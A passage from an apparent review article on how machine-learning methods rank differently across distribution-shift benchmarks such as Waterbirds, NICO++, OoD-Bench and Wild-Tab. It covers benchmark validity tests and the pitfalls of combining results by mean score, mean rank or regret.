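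Wiles and colleagues built three kinds of training set. Under spurious correlation, shape and colour mostly go together. For example, most hearts might be red and most ellipses blue. Under low-data drift, only a few shapes are red, and under unseen data shift, none are. The test set contains every combination of shape and colour equally often. They ran their 19 methods with five seeds per setting and also varied the amount of data and the number of wrong labels. In total, they trained more than 85,000 models.

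The best method depended on the type of shift. Under spurious correlation, learned augmentation with CycleGAN did best on average across the datasets. CycleGAN is a network that learns to change one attribute of an image and keep the rest, so it can supply combinations that are rare in training, for example by turning a red heart blue. Under low-data drift, pretraining on ImageNet did best. Under unseen data shift, pretraining and standard augmentation ranked best overall.

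These averages hide differences between datasets. Under unseen data shift, pretraining did best on the simple datasets but not on the realistic ones. Augmentation or DANN did best on Camelyon17, while a vision transformer and, surprisingly, a much simpler multilayer perceptron did best on iWildCam. Pretraining also didn't help on Camelyon17 under spurious correlation. Single augmentations were just as inconsistent. Inverting the colours raised accuracy on dSprites and Shapes3D but lowered it on MPI3D, SmallNORB and iWildCam.

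Even the choice of label affected whether the methods could be usefully ranked. When Wiles and colleagues trained models to predict colour in dSprites with some shapes left out, every method was almost perfectly accurate, so a ranking would have been meaningless. When the label was shape and some colours were left out, the methods differed, although the images and the kind of shift were the same.

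Other changes had less effect. Adding wrong labels left the relative performance of methods fairly consistent. Reducing the amount of data hurt hand-designed augmentation, while pretraining and CycleGAN kept their advantage.

### Diversity shift and correlation shift

If rankings depend on the kind of shift, benchmarks with the same kind of shift might agree. *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) divides shifts into two kinds. Diversity shift occurs when some features appear only in training or only in use, as with unseen domains. Correlation shift occurs when a feature's link to the label changes, as with spurious correlations. Researchers still use this division, which *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), a paper on additive models, calls "particularly useful".

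Let *z* be a feature that does not determine the label, with density *p*(*z*) in training and *q*(*z*) in use. Ye and colleagues define

diversity shift = ½ ∫<sub>*S*</sub> |*p*(*z*) − *q*(*z*)| d*z*

correlation shift = ½ ∫<sub>*T*</sub> √(*p*(*z*) *q*(*z*)) Σ<sub>*y*</sub> |*p*(*y* | *z*) − *q*(*y* | *z*)| d*z*

where *S* contains the values of *z* that occur on only one side and *T* those that occur on both. Each measure lies between 0 and 1.

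Suppose that half of the training slides come from scanner A, where 10% contain tumour, and half from scanner B, where 90% do. In use, half of the slides come from scanner B and half from a new scanner C, and 50% of the slides from each contain tumour. Scanner A appears only in training and scanner C only in use, so the diversity shift is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. For scanner B, the shares of tumour and healthy slides each change by 0.4 between training and use, so the correlation shift is ½ × √(0.5 × 0.5) × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.2.

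Nobody has a list of the relevant features for real images, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell training examples from test examples, estimate the densities of the features it learns, and compute the integrals from those densities. Most of the datasets they measured have mainly one kind of shift.

They then compared ERM and 15 other methods on four datasets with mainly diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three with mainly correlation shift (Colored MNIST, NICO and a version of the face dataset CelebA). Most methods beat ERM on at most one of the two groups.

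That supports separating the two kinds of shift, but it doesn't show that benchmarks agree within a group. The accuracies that Ye and colleagues report for the diversity-shift datasets allow a check. These are the Spearman correlations between the rankings of all 16 methods:

| | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office-Home | 0.34 | | |
| Terra Incognita | 0.36 | −0.08 | |
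| Camelyon17 | −0.21 | −0.21 | 0.26 |

With 16 methods, a correlation has to be at least about 0.5 in either direction before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and none of these is that large. Noise explains some of the weak agreement, since 15 of the 16 methods are within 1.8 points of each other on Office-Home, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. Among those 15 methods, the correlation between PACS and Office-Home is 0.20. If the reported margins are standard errors, as in DomainBed, whose code Ye and colleagues adapted, the reliabilities are about 0.8 for PACS and 0.55 for Office-Home, and correcting for noise raises the correlation only to 0.3.

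The remaining method, MLDG, shows why Pearson's correlation can mislead. It came last on all four datasets, by 2 to 10 points. The Pearson correlation between PACS and Camelyon17 is 0.76 with MLDG included, which looks like strong agreement, but −0.28 without it.

Ye and colleagues also rank methods by a score that adds 1 for each dataset where a method beats ERM and subtracts 1 for each where it does worse. MMD ties for first place with a score of +2, even though its average accuracy is 0.8 points below ERM's. This is possible because its 4.3-point loss on Terra Incognita counts only as much as a 0.2-point gain on PACS.

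Results on Camelyon17 differed greatly from those in *WILDS*. ERM reached 94.7% here, compared with 70.3% in *WILDS*, and CORAL trailed ERM by 0.5 points rather than 10.8. The two studies must have trained or tested their models differently, so results on datasets with the same name are not necessarily comparable.

### Waterbirds and NICO++

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, studied shifts in the frequencies of groups. Their benchmark, SubpopBench, covers 20 methods and 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, with more than 10,000 trained models. They treat each input as a combination of core content *c*, which is what makes a bird a waterbird, and an attribute *a*, such as the background:

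*P*(*y* | *x*) = [*P*(*c* | *y*) / *P*(*c*)] · [*P*(*a* | *y*, *c*) / *P*(*a* | *c*)] · *P*(*y*)

The first factor is the evidence from the content, which Yang and colleagues assume stays the same. The second is the evidence from the attribute. If waterbirds usually appear over water in the training data, a water background raises this factor for the class "waterbird", and the model becomes too confident in that class when the background is water. The last factor is how common the class is. Spurious correlations and rare attributes distort the second factor, and rare classes distort the last. Yang and colleagues add a fourth problem, attributes that never appear in training. They found that existing methods help with some of these problems but not others.

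Bell and colleagues used published worst-group accuracies to compute Pearson correlations between datasets. Waterbirds and CelebA, both popular tests for spurious correlations, were only mildly correlated, and Waterbirds and NICO++ were negatively correlated. DFR, which retrains the last layer of a network on data with balanced groups, was the best method on Waterbirds but the second-worst on NICO++. Bell and colleagues found similar disagreement between the datasets in *WILDS*.

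The methods' published scores had similar standard deviations on the two datasets, 6.2 points on Waterbirds and 5.8 on NICO++. Bell and colleagues therefore rule out the explanation that all methods score about the same on one of the datasets, which would make their order there arbitrary.

A better explanation is that the two datasets pose different problems. Waterbirds has two classes, two backgrounds and a strong spurious correlation. Its largest group makes up 73% of the training data, and its smallest has only 56 images. NICO++ has 60 classes and six attributes, giving 360 groups. The largest contains 1.3% of the data, and at least one has no training images. Yang and colleagues list rare attributes, rare classes and unseen attributes as problems in NICO++, but not spurious correlation. DFR's rebalancing addresses the main problem in Waterbirds, but it may help little when there are hundreds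 of small groups.

NICO++ scores are also noisy, because the test set has about 49 images per group on average, so one image can change worst-group accuracy by about 2 points. When Bell and colleagues ran the methods themselves, GroupDRO scored 33.33%, resampling 35.56%, and the winner, a loss function that emphasises difficult examples, 37.78%. These scores match 15, 16 and 17 correct answers out of 45, so one or two images may have decided the order. The winner on Waterbirds changed in these runs too, from DFR to LISA, which blends training examples from different groups.

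### Degrees of the same shift

Rankings can change even when the task and the kind of shift stay the same. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) tests this with handwritten digits and ten levels of added noise, from barely visible to severe. It compares ERM with more than 20 domain generalization methods, using many initial weights and hyperparameter settings.

The models that did best under mild noise were often much worse than others under stronger noise. In one case, the average accuracy of the best models at one noise level dropped by more than 10% at a slightly higher level. Many methods, including ERM, did well under mild noise and failed under strong noise. Others were far better than ERM under strong noise but much worse elsewhere. A benchmark with only one noise level would have favoured whichever group did better at that level.

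The researchers examined which parts of the image the models used. ERM relied on small local details, which are very predictive in clean images but disappear under strong enough noise. CAD, the most accurate method under the strongest noise, used different patterns that the noise did not erase. Both methods were highly accurate on clean digits, so clean accuracy did not predict their difference under noise. The result held for larger networks, though with smaller differences, and the researchers saw a similar result in photographs they darkened to imitate low light.

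Testing only under severe shift isn't enough, because the results may not hold under mild shift. Models trained on clean and very noisy digits also handled mild noise well. But with rotated digits, training on the largest rotations could reduce accuracy on the smallest ones. For a hospital group, a ranking from a hospital with a very unusual stain may not apply to one whose stain differs only slightly.

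### Tables of numbers

Most of this evidence comes from images, but *Wild-Tab* (Kolesnikov, 2023) compares ERM with nine other methods on tables of numbers, following DomainBed's tuning procedure. Two of the three datasets concern the power use of cargo ships, one with synthetic measurements and one with real ones, and the third concerns air temperature. The test data come from later dates than the training data and from different wind speeds or climates. The table shows some of the methods' average absolute error on the test data, where lower is better.

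| Method | Synthetic ship data (kW) | Real ship data (kW) | Weather (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 932 | 1,576 | 1.741 |
| MMD | 917 | 1,579 | 1.737 |
| CORAL | 916 | 1,679 | 1.741 |
| GroupDRO | 934 | 1,784 | 1.734 |
| IB-IRM | 1,136 | 1,531 | 1.759 |

IB-IRM, a version of IRM that also limits how much information the features carry, ranked last of ten methods on the synthetic ship data and first on the real ship data. GroupDRO ranked last on the real ship data and first on weather. Across the ten methods, the Spearman correlation is −0.17 between the two ship datasets, −0.33 between real ship data and weather, and 0.48 between synthetic ship data and weather. Ten methods are too few to distinguish any of these correlations from zero, but they give no sign that the ranking on synthetic ship data predicts the ranking on real ship data.

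Many of the differences are too small to matter. On weather, the best and worst methods differ by less than 0.04 °C. On the real ship data, IB-IRM's lead over ERM is 45 kW, while the margin of error for ERM alone is 133 kW. MMD and ERM both had errors within about 3% of the best on all three datasets, although MMD never came first.

### A comparison without distribution shift

Perhaps rankings would change this much between any two datasets, with or without distribution shift. The meta-learning study by Setlur and colleagues provides a control for this possibility. Its OOD tests, unlike its ID tests, use new tasks with classes or attributes that the model never trained on.

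The study compares four methods. Prototypical networks assign an image to the class whose average example is nearest. A second method fits a ridge regression to the features, and a third fits a support vector machine (SVM). FO-MAML adjusts the whole network with a few training steps. The table shows how accurately each method recognises types of shoes in the Zappos dataset and classes of photographs in miniImageNet.

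| Method | Zappos, ID | Zappos, OOD | miniImageNet, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical networks | 86.6 | 74.7 | 76.2 |
| Ridge regression | 85.6 | 73.5 | 77.2 |
| SVM | 85.1 | 72.8 | 77.7 |
| FO-MAML | 80.1 | 68.1 | 76.0 |

The methods ranked in the same order on all six ID benchmarks, which included handwriting, shoes and photographs, except for a near-tie on handwriting, where FO-MAML could not run. The top three methods ranked in opposite orders on the OOD benchmarks, and the Spearman correlation between the last two columns is 0.2.

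This suggests that distribution shift makes rankings less stable, and that changing the dataset alone doesn't necessarily have that effect. The evidence is limited because three of the four methods are closely related and differ by only a few points. Shift also didn't always change the order. The OOD ranking on Zappos is the same as the ID ranking, and miniImageNet is the exception.

Distribution shift also made it harder to choose among versions of a single model. Researchers usually save several versions during training and keep the one that does best on validation classes. Setlur and colleagues used Kendall's correlation to compare how these versions ranked on validation and test classes, and found that the rankings agreed less on the OOD benchmarks than on the ID ones. On one OOD benchmark, choosing by validation accuracy lowered test accuracy by 0.7 to 1.2 points, while the best versions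 of different methods often differed by less than 1.5 points.

### Which results carry over

Some results hold across many benchmarks, mostly those about broad families of methods with large effects. Pretraining and standard augmentation helped in many of the settings that Wiles and colleagues tested. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) similarly found that larger models and augmentation could improve accuracy on four new datasets of real-world shifts. It also found that improvements on artificial benchmarks could carry over to real shifts, which earlier work had disputed. But no method tested in the paper helped consistently across all the shifts. Methods that consistently helped with changes in texture and fine image detail did not help with some others, such as a change of geographic location.

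The strongest evidence for stable rankings comes from a related problem. People testing a model can't label every input, so they use test-selection metrics to decide which ones to label. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 of these metrics on images, text and Android apps under five kinds of shift. The metrics' rankings remained largely stable. For finding a classifier's errors, DSA, which selects inputs that look surprising compared with the training data, was in the top statistical group in 21 of 22 settings. It found an average of 105 errors per 125 selected inputs, compared with 59 for the next best metric.

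Leads this large remain despite noise and changes in the data, but the smaller differences in the same study were less stable. On handwritten digits, the metrics' error counts under label shift and under a natural shift have a Spearman correlation of 0.74. The same five metrics ranked at the top in the same order under both shifts. Among the other ten, the correlation is only 0.08, so the overall agreement comes from the large gap between the two groups.

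There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to training methods. Half of the inputs in each shifted test set were in-distribution, which makes the test sets more alike than two separate OOD benchmarks would be. The ranking of metrics also changed completely with the goal. When the goal was to estimate a classifier's accuracy, DSA was the worst metric, with an average error of 73 points, and random selection was the best, at about 2 points.

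Very poor results also tend to repeat across benchmarks within a study. FO-MAML came last on every benchmark where Setlur and colleagues ran it, and MLDG came last on all four diversity-shift datasets in *OoD-Bench*. Before rejecting a method for this reason, it helps to check a second study. In DomainBed, MLDG was only 0.2 points behind ERM on average with training-domain validation, so its poor results in *OoD-Bench* may be due to its settings or code. DANN was in the bottom half on all three *Wild-Tab* datasets but among the best on Camelyon17 in the experiments by Wiles and colleagues.

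The method that scores best on one dataset is rarely the best on another. How much this matters depends on the regret, which is the accuracy lost by using the winner from one dataset on another instead of that dataset's own winner. The table shows the regret, in accuracy points, for the diversity-shift datasets in *OoD-Bench*. ERDG, the winner on Camelyon17, is another method that tries to make features similar across domains.

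| Method chosen | PACS | Office-Home | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSC (won on PACS and Terra Incognita) | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| MMD (tied for first on Office-Home) | 1.1 | 0.0 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| ERDG (won on Camelyon17) | 2.3 | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| ERM | 1.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Someone who chose MMD based on its Office-Home results would lose 5.3 points on Terra Incognita. Someone who chose RSC based on its PACS results would never lose more than 0.9 points, even though the rankings on PACS and Office-Home have a correlation of only 0.34. ERM wasn't the best method on any benchmark, but someone who chose it would never lose more than 1.3 points.

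## Checking that a benchmark tests the problem it is used for

When two benchmarks rank the same training methods differently, as Waterbirds and NICO++ do, one of them may not test the problem researchers use it for. Repeating the experiments can't reveal this, because a benchmark can produce the same ranking every time and still test the wrong problem.

### Construct validity and convergent validity

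A benchmark has construct validity if it measures what people use it to measure. Suppose the hospital group wants to know which method stops a model from relying on the scanner. It finds a benchmark with slides from two scanners, but the slides from one scanner are also blurred. A method could do well by coping with blur, so a high score would be weak evidence that it stops the model from relying on the scanner.

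Social scientists often check construct validity by comparing tests. Convergent validity means that a test agrees with other tests of the same thing, and discriminant validity means that it agrees less with tests of different things. A new depression questionnaire should give similar results to an established one, but not to an intelligence test.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to 56 benchmarks for language models. They ranked 53 models on each benchmark and compared the rankings. BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its ranking was closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Picking the model with the best BBQ-accuracy may therefore mean picking the best reasoner. In some cases, benchmarks with a similar format agreed more than benchmarks for the same concept, so agreement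 alone doesn't prove that two benchmarks measure the same thing.

Checking convergent validity normally requires an established test to compare with, and Desai and colleagues point out that few AI benchmarks, if any, are established. When two unvalidated benchmarks disagree, either could be invalid, or both could be valid but based on different definitions of a vague concept such as reasoning. Desai and colleagues therefore compare each benchmark with all the others for the same concept.

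*Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 language benchmarks and found that many had no clear definition of what they measured. Only about half of the papers discussed validity. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### Three tests for spurious-correlation benchmarks

Bell and colleagues propose three tests for benchmarks of how well methods handle spurious correlations:

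1. ERM must fail on some group. Train a model with ERM, measure its accuracy on each group, and take the standard deviation across groups. If ERM does equally well on every group, there is no problem for other methods to fix. Many popular OOD benchmarks may have a similar flaw, since their shifts do not make spurious features harmful, as *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues.
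2. The benchmark must separate methods. Measure each method's worst-group accuracy and take the standard deviation across methods.
3. The benchmark must agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty. Correlate the methods' scores with their scores on each of the other benchmarks, and check whether the correlation falls as the difference in difficulty grows. The result is the slope of a fitted line, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.

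They applied the tests to datasets from SubpopBench and to two new ones that they built as checks. Citybirds is made like Waterbirds, by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, but the backgrounds are urban or rural instead of land or water, so it should be as valid as Waterbirds. Animals vs. Plants contains photographs from Asia and Europe, with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. A simple classifier could not guess the continent better than chance, so this dataset has no spurious correlation that a model could easily use.

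### Measuring difficulty with K

The third test needs a measure of how much difficulty a spurious correlation causes. Bell and colleagues argue that this difficulty depends on how often the spurious attribute and the class occur together, and on how easily the model learns each.

To capture all three, they train the same network twice. One version uses ERM. The other uses reweighting, with each example's weight inversely proportional to the size of its group, which penalizes the model for relying on the spurious correlation. They then compare how well the two models predict the correct labels in the worst test group:

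*K* = log [ *P*(*Y*<sub>wg</sub> | *X*<sub>wg</sub>, *M*<sub>RW</sub>) / *P*(*Y*<sub>wg</sub> | *X*<sub>wg</sub>, *M*<sub>ERM</sub>) ]

Here *X*<sub>wg</sub> stands for the inputs in that group, *Y*<sub>wg</sub> for their correct labels, and *M*<sub>RW</sub> and *M*<sub>ERM</sub> for the two models. K is positive if the reweighted model predicts the labels better, and near zero if reweighting makes little difference.

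Suppose the ERM model gives the correct label a probability of 0.20 for each waterbird on land, and the reweighted model gives it 0.75. Then K = log(0.75 / 0.20) = 1.32, the value Bell and colleagues report for Waterbirds. This example assumes that K is an average per image, which seems likely because a sum over hundreds of images would usually be much larger.

A common alternative is mutual information, which measures how much the attribute reveals about the class:

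*I*(*Y*; *A*) = Σ<sub>*y*,*a*</sub> *P*(*y*, *a*) log [ *P*(*y*, *a*) / (*P*(*y*) *P*(*a*)) ]

The mutual information depends only on the labels, not on what a model can learn. If someone replaced every background in Waterbirds with random noise, it would stay the same, even though a model could no longer use the background.

Two features can also have the same mutual information with the label but very different effects on the model. *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* describes a language model fine-tuned to tell code from prose. In training, all the code was in Spanish and all the prose in English, so either feature predicted the label perfectly. On English code and Spanish prose, the model classified the passages by language.

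Bell and colleagues checked K on altered datasets where they knew how it should change:

- Strengthening the link between bird and background in Waterbirds, or between hair colour and gender in CelebA, raised K.
- Adding noise to the backgrounds in Waterbirds, or replacing them with plain grey, lowered K. Noise did not lower it in a version where bird and background were unrelated.
- Adding noise to the birds raised K, because the background became more useful by comparison.

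Mutual information responded to the first change but not to the noise. K was also fairly insensitive to training details. When Bell and colleagues used GroupDRO instead of reweighting, the new K values correlated at 0.97 with the original ones. Changing the learning rate or batch size gave correlations above 0.9.

### Which benchmarks pass

The table shows the results for ten benchmarks. The third and fourth columns are standard deviations in accuracy points.

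| Benchmark | K | ERM across groups | Across methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 |
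| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

A convergent validity of 0.41 means that a benchmark's correlation with Waterbirds tends to be 0.41 lower for each unit of difference in K. CelebA's K is 1.07 higher than Waterbirds', so their correlation should be about 0.44 lower than if they had the same K.

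Bell and colleagues conclude that ImageNetBG fails all three tests, while MultiNLI and Animals vs. Plants fail only the third. The result for Animals vs. Plants is reassuring, because they built it to have no usable spurious correlation. It also shows why the first two tests aren't enough, since ERM's accuracy can differ between groups just because some are harder.

In MultiNLI, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The supposed spurious attribute is a negation word such as "not". *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) still uses MultiNLI in this way. Its group sizes show that about three quarters of the training pairs with a negation word are contradictions, but only 7% of all pairs contain one. Bell and colleagues stress that they are criticising the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its creators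 did not intend, not the dataset itself.

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) compares methods on four benchmarks that do better in the table. Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments all have a convergent validity of at least 0.24. However, Bell and colleagues say that nobody should use CelebA for benchmarking, because its binary gender labels, which annotators assigned from photographs, could reinforce harmful views about gender.

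### Small differences without a cut-off

Bell and colleagues don't state a cut-off for any of the tests. MetaShift passes the second test with a standard deviation of 2.95 points, and ImageNetBG fails it with 2.16. Bell and colleagues acknowledge that outliers can affect standard deviations, as one does on MetaShift. In the SubpopBench results that Yang and colleagues published, where training used the group labels, the standard deviation across methods on MetaShift was 2.9 points with the worst method, LfF, and 1.5 points without it. On ImageNetBG, it was also 1.5 points without LfF. Most of the MetaShift scores are consistent with a worst group of 65 test images, in which case 1.5 points would be a single image.

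A benchmark can also fail the second test because every method does badly on it. Bell and colleagues acknowledge this but don't expect it to matter in practice, as long as ERM is among the methods and the benchmark passes the first test. They may be too optimistic. If every known method failed as badly as ERM at a new hospital, a benchmark that showed this would validly measure an unsolved problem, although it wouldn't help anyone choose among those methods.

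ImageNetBG tests whether models rely on backgrounds, but it has no background labels, so its groups are its nine classes. Comparing accuracy across classes can't show whether misleading backgrounds cause errors. The reported standard deviation of 0.65 also looks too low. In the SubpopBench results, ERM's accuracy was 88.4% on average and 81.0% on the worst class, which implies a standard deviation of at least 2.6 points across nine classes. That would still be the lowest in the table, but ImageNetBG's failure on the test shows more about its missing labels than about whether ERM relies on backgrounds. Bell and colleagues distinguish between having a property and passing their current test for it, and say that their first two tests depend on well-defined groups.

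### What K measures

K can be high without a spurious correlation, although the third test uses it to measure the difficulty that such a correlation causes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 training slides are healthy and 100 contain tumour, and each class comes equally from two scanners. Scanner and diagnosis are then independent, so their mutual information is zero. The four combinations of diagnosis and scanner form groups of 450, 450, 50 and 50 slides, so weighting the groups equally gives each tumour slide nine times the weight of a healthy one. If ERM misses many tumours because they are rare, the reweighted model will probably do better on the worst group, which would make K positive.

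Something like this may be happening in CheXpert, where the attributes are race and gender. Yang and colleagues measured a mutual information between attributes and labels of less than 0.001, compared with 0.37 for Waterbirds. Yet K is slightly higher for CheXpert, at 1.35 against 1.32. The rarer class makes up about 10% of the CheXpert data, so reweighting probably helps mainly by correcting class imbalance. Yang and colleagues list rare classes and rare attributes as problems in CheXpert, but not spurious correlation.

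Class imbalance doesn't always produce a high K. Animals vs. Plants has the same group sizes as Waterbirds, and so the same class imbalance, but its K is only 0.22. The checks with altered datasets also show that K responds to spurious correlations. K seems to measure how much reweighting helps the worst group, whatever the reason. This may make it useful for choosing a method, but a high K doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for spurious correlations.

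K also requires accurate attribute labels. When Bell and colleagues randomly changed some of the labels, K became worse at detecting the spurious correlation. Even accurate labels cover only the attributes that someone thought to record. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations* found that the group labels in standard benchmarks miss some of the spurious correlations in the images. A benchmark with a good K may also cover only part of the problem. According to *Spawrious*, some earlier benchmarks only link one class with one attribute, but spurious correlations can also link several classes with several attributes.

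### How much the third test can show

A low score on the third test has at least three possible explanations. The benchmark may not measure how well methods handle spurious correlations. K may be a poor measure of similarity between benchmarks. The ranking of methods may not depend much on the difficulty that K measures. If a benchmark agreed equally well with all the others, its slope would be zero and it would fail the test, even if its ranking was correct.

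MultiNLI illustrates the second possibility. Its K of −0.15 suggests that penalizing the spurious correlation doesn't help. But in the SubpopBench results, GroupDRO raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 76.0%, while reweighting raised it only to 68.8%. K may miss a difficulty that another method can address. The correlation of 0.97 between the two versions of K is some evidence against this, but two measures can correlate highly across many datasets and still disagree on one.

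K values for images and text also aren't comparable, because K depends on the network, and Bell and colleagues used ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. They leave out CivilComments for this reason when they use K to pick a method, but the table still gives convergent validity scores for CivilComments and MultiNLI. Each has only one other text benchmark to compare with, and one point isn't enough to fit a line, so both scores must rely on comparisons with image benchmarks. MultiNLI's failure and CivilComments' pass are therefore both weak evidence.

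The other slopes come from lines through about ten points at most, and the table gives no margins of error. Some of the points are also not very independent, because Waterbirds and Citybirds have the same K, construction and group sizes. Their agreement pulls both lines up where the difference in K is zero, which helps give them the two highest scores. Some of this agreement may come from their shared design, as in the study by Desai and colleagues.

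Each point is a Pearson correlation, which one unusual method can change a lot. In the SubpopBench results, the correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA is 0.38, but it rises to 0.70 without MMD, a method that scored 83.9% on Waterbirds and only 24.4% on CelebA. That change of 0.32 is most of the 0.44 drop that the third test predicts for two benchmarks that differ this much in K. The test is worth repeating with rank correlations and with one method left out at a time.

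The three tests are useful for finding problems, even if they can't settle whether a benchmark is valid. One example is Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. Vision models often do worse on images from non-Western regions, and a researcher might try to fix this with methods for spurious correlations. But K is low for Dollar Street, and Bell and colleagues question whether such methods would address the cause.

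### A checklist before trusting a ranking

1. Write down the failure you want to prevent, and check that the benchmark has labels for it. For the hospital group, this means knowing which scanner produced each slide.
2. Compare ERM's accuracy across groups. Count the test examples in the worst group and work out how many points one example is worth.
3. Remove the suspected cause and test ERM again, for example by making the backgrounds grey or balancing the scanners within each class. If the gap between groups stays the same, something else is causing it.
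4. Compare the differences between methods with the variation between repeated runs. Then leave out the most extreme method and see whether the benchmark still separates the others.
5. Compare the ranking with one from a benchmark that poses the same problem with different images, and with one that poses a different problem. If it agrees more with the second, find out why before using it.

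## Combining many results into one recommendation

Even valid benchmarks can rank training methods differently. Someone who needs one method has to combine the results, usually by averaging them, and the same scores can favor different methods depending on how they are combined.

Suppose three methods have these accuracies, in percent, on four datasets:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Mean | Mean rank | Largest regret |
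|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97 | 60 | 60 | 79 | 74.0 | 2.00 | 8 |
| B | 80 | 68 | 68 | 75 | 72.75 | 1.75 | 17 |
| C | 90 | 65 | 65 | 74 | 73.5 | 2.25 | 7 |

A has the best mean score. B has the best mean rank, (3 + 1 + 1 + 2) / 4 = 1.75. C has the smallest worst-case regret. The best scores on the four datasets are 97, 68, 68 and 79, and C falls at most 7 points below the best on any dataset, compared with 8 for A and 17 for B.

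The mean suits someone who will meet many cases like these and wants the most correct answers overall. It always ranks methods in the same order as mean regret. Mean rank ignores the size of the gaps between methods. It counts B's 17-point loss to A on dataset 1 the same as A's 8-point loss to B on dataset 2, because both are gaps of two places. Worst-case regret suits someone who will face a single dataset and can't tell which of the four it will resemble. However, each method's worst-case regret depends on a single dataset, so noise matters more, and C beats A on this measure by only one point.

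### What an average assumes

A plain average assumes that the suite's mix of settings resembles the user's. Suppose a share *p* of a user's cases resemble datasets 2 and 3, and the rest are split equally between datasets 1 and 4. The expected accuracies are then

- A: 88(1 − *p*) + 60*p*
- B: 77.5(1 − *p*) + 68*p*
- C: 82(1 − *p*) + 65*p*

A is best when *p* is below about 0.55, C between 0.55 and 0.60, and B above 0.60. The plain average sets *p* to 0.5 because the suite happens to contain two datasets of each kind. Adding one more dataset of the second kind would raise *p* to 0.6, and A would no longer be best.

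Averaging also gives a point the same weight on every dataset, so the datasets with the largest gaps between methods have the most influence. Without dataset 1, method A drops from first to last. Similarly, in DomainBed, Colored MNIST alone put IRM's average above ERM's under oracle selection. In *Wild-Tab*, the datasets use different units, and an average of kilowatts and degrees would be meaningless.

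Converting scores to a common scale doesn't remove the problem. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular data, defines a method's "improvability" as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than its own, averaged over datasets. This is close to regret as a share of the method's own error. *TabICLv2* (2026), which introduces a model for such data, mainly reports improvability because it is easy to interpret. Unlike Elo ratings, which depend only on which method wins each comparison, improvability also reflects the size of the differences. In the example, A's improvability is 10%, B's 25% and C's 27%, where lower is better. C now comes last because its 10% error on dataset 1 is more than three times A's 3%. Whether that matters more than C's 5-point lead over A on datasets 2 and 3 depends on how serious errors are for the user.

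### How an irrelevant method can change the order

If C is removed, A and B each win on two datasets and both have a mean rank of 1.5, even though their scores haven't changed. B had the better mean rank only because C ranked between them on three datasets, which added a place to B's lead on two of them and to A's lead on the third.

Research papers can create this effect by accident when they list several versions of a new method. Suppose a paper adds three versions of A that score one, two and three points below A on every dataset. Where A beats B, all three versions also beat B, which drops to fifth. Where B wins, A still comes second, so A's mean rank stays at 1.5 while B's worsens to 3.

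Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015), in *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, found that whether the difference between two methods counts as statistically significant can also depend on which other methods are in the comparison. They compared two of seven classifiers on 54 datasets with a standard test based on mean ranks, repeating the test with each of the ten possible pairs of the other five classifiers included. The difference was significant in seven of the ten cases. A test that used only the two classifiers' own scores, and so did not depend on the others, gave a p-value of 0.0002.

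The economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that no voting rule can avoid all such problems. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply the theorem to benchmarks by treating datasets as voters and methods as candidates. With at least three methods and three datasets, no rule that uses only the datasets' rankings can always produce a consistent overall ranking and meet all of these conditions:

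- It works for any combination of rankings.
- If every dataset ranks A above B, so does the overall ranking.
- No single dataset always decides the order.
- The order of A and B depends only on how each dataset orders A and B. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Mean rank violates the last condition. Mean accuracy uses the scores themselves, so adding C cannot change the order of A and B. However, mean accuracy assumes that points are comparable across benchmarks.

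Another option is to compare methods in pairs and count the datasets each one wins. This meets the last condition, but the results may not form a ranking. In the example, A ties with both B and C, yet B beats C on three of the four datasets. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (2023) keeps such comparisons in a table, where no entry changes when someone adds or removes another method.

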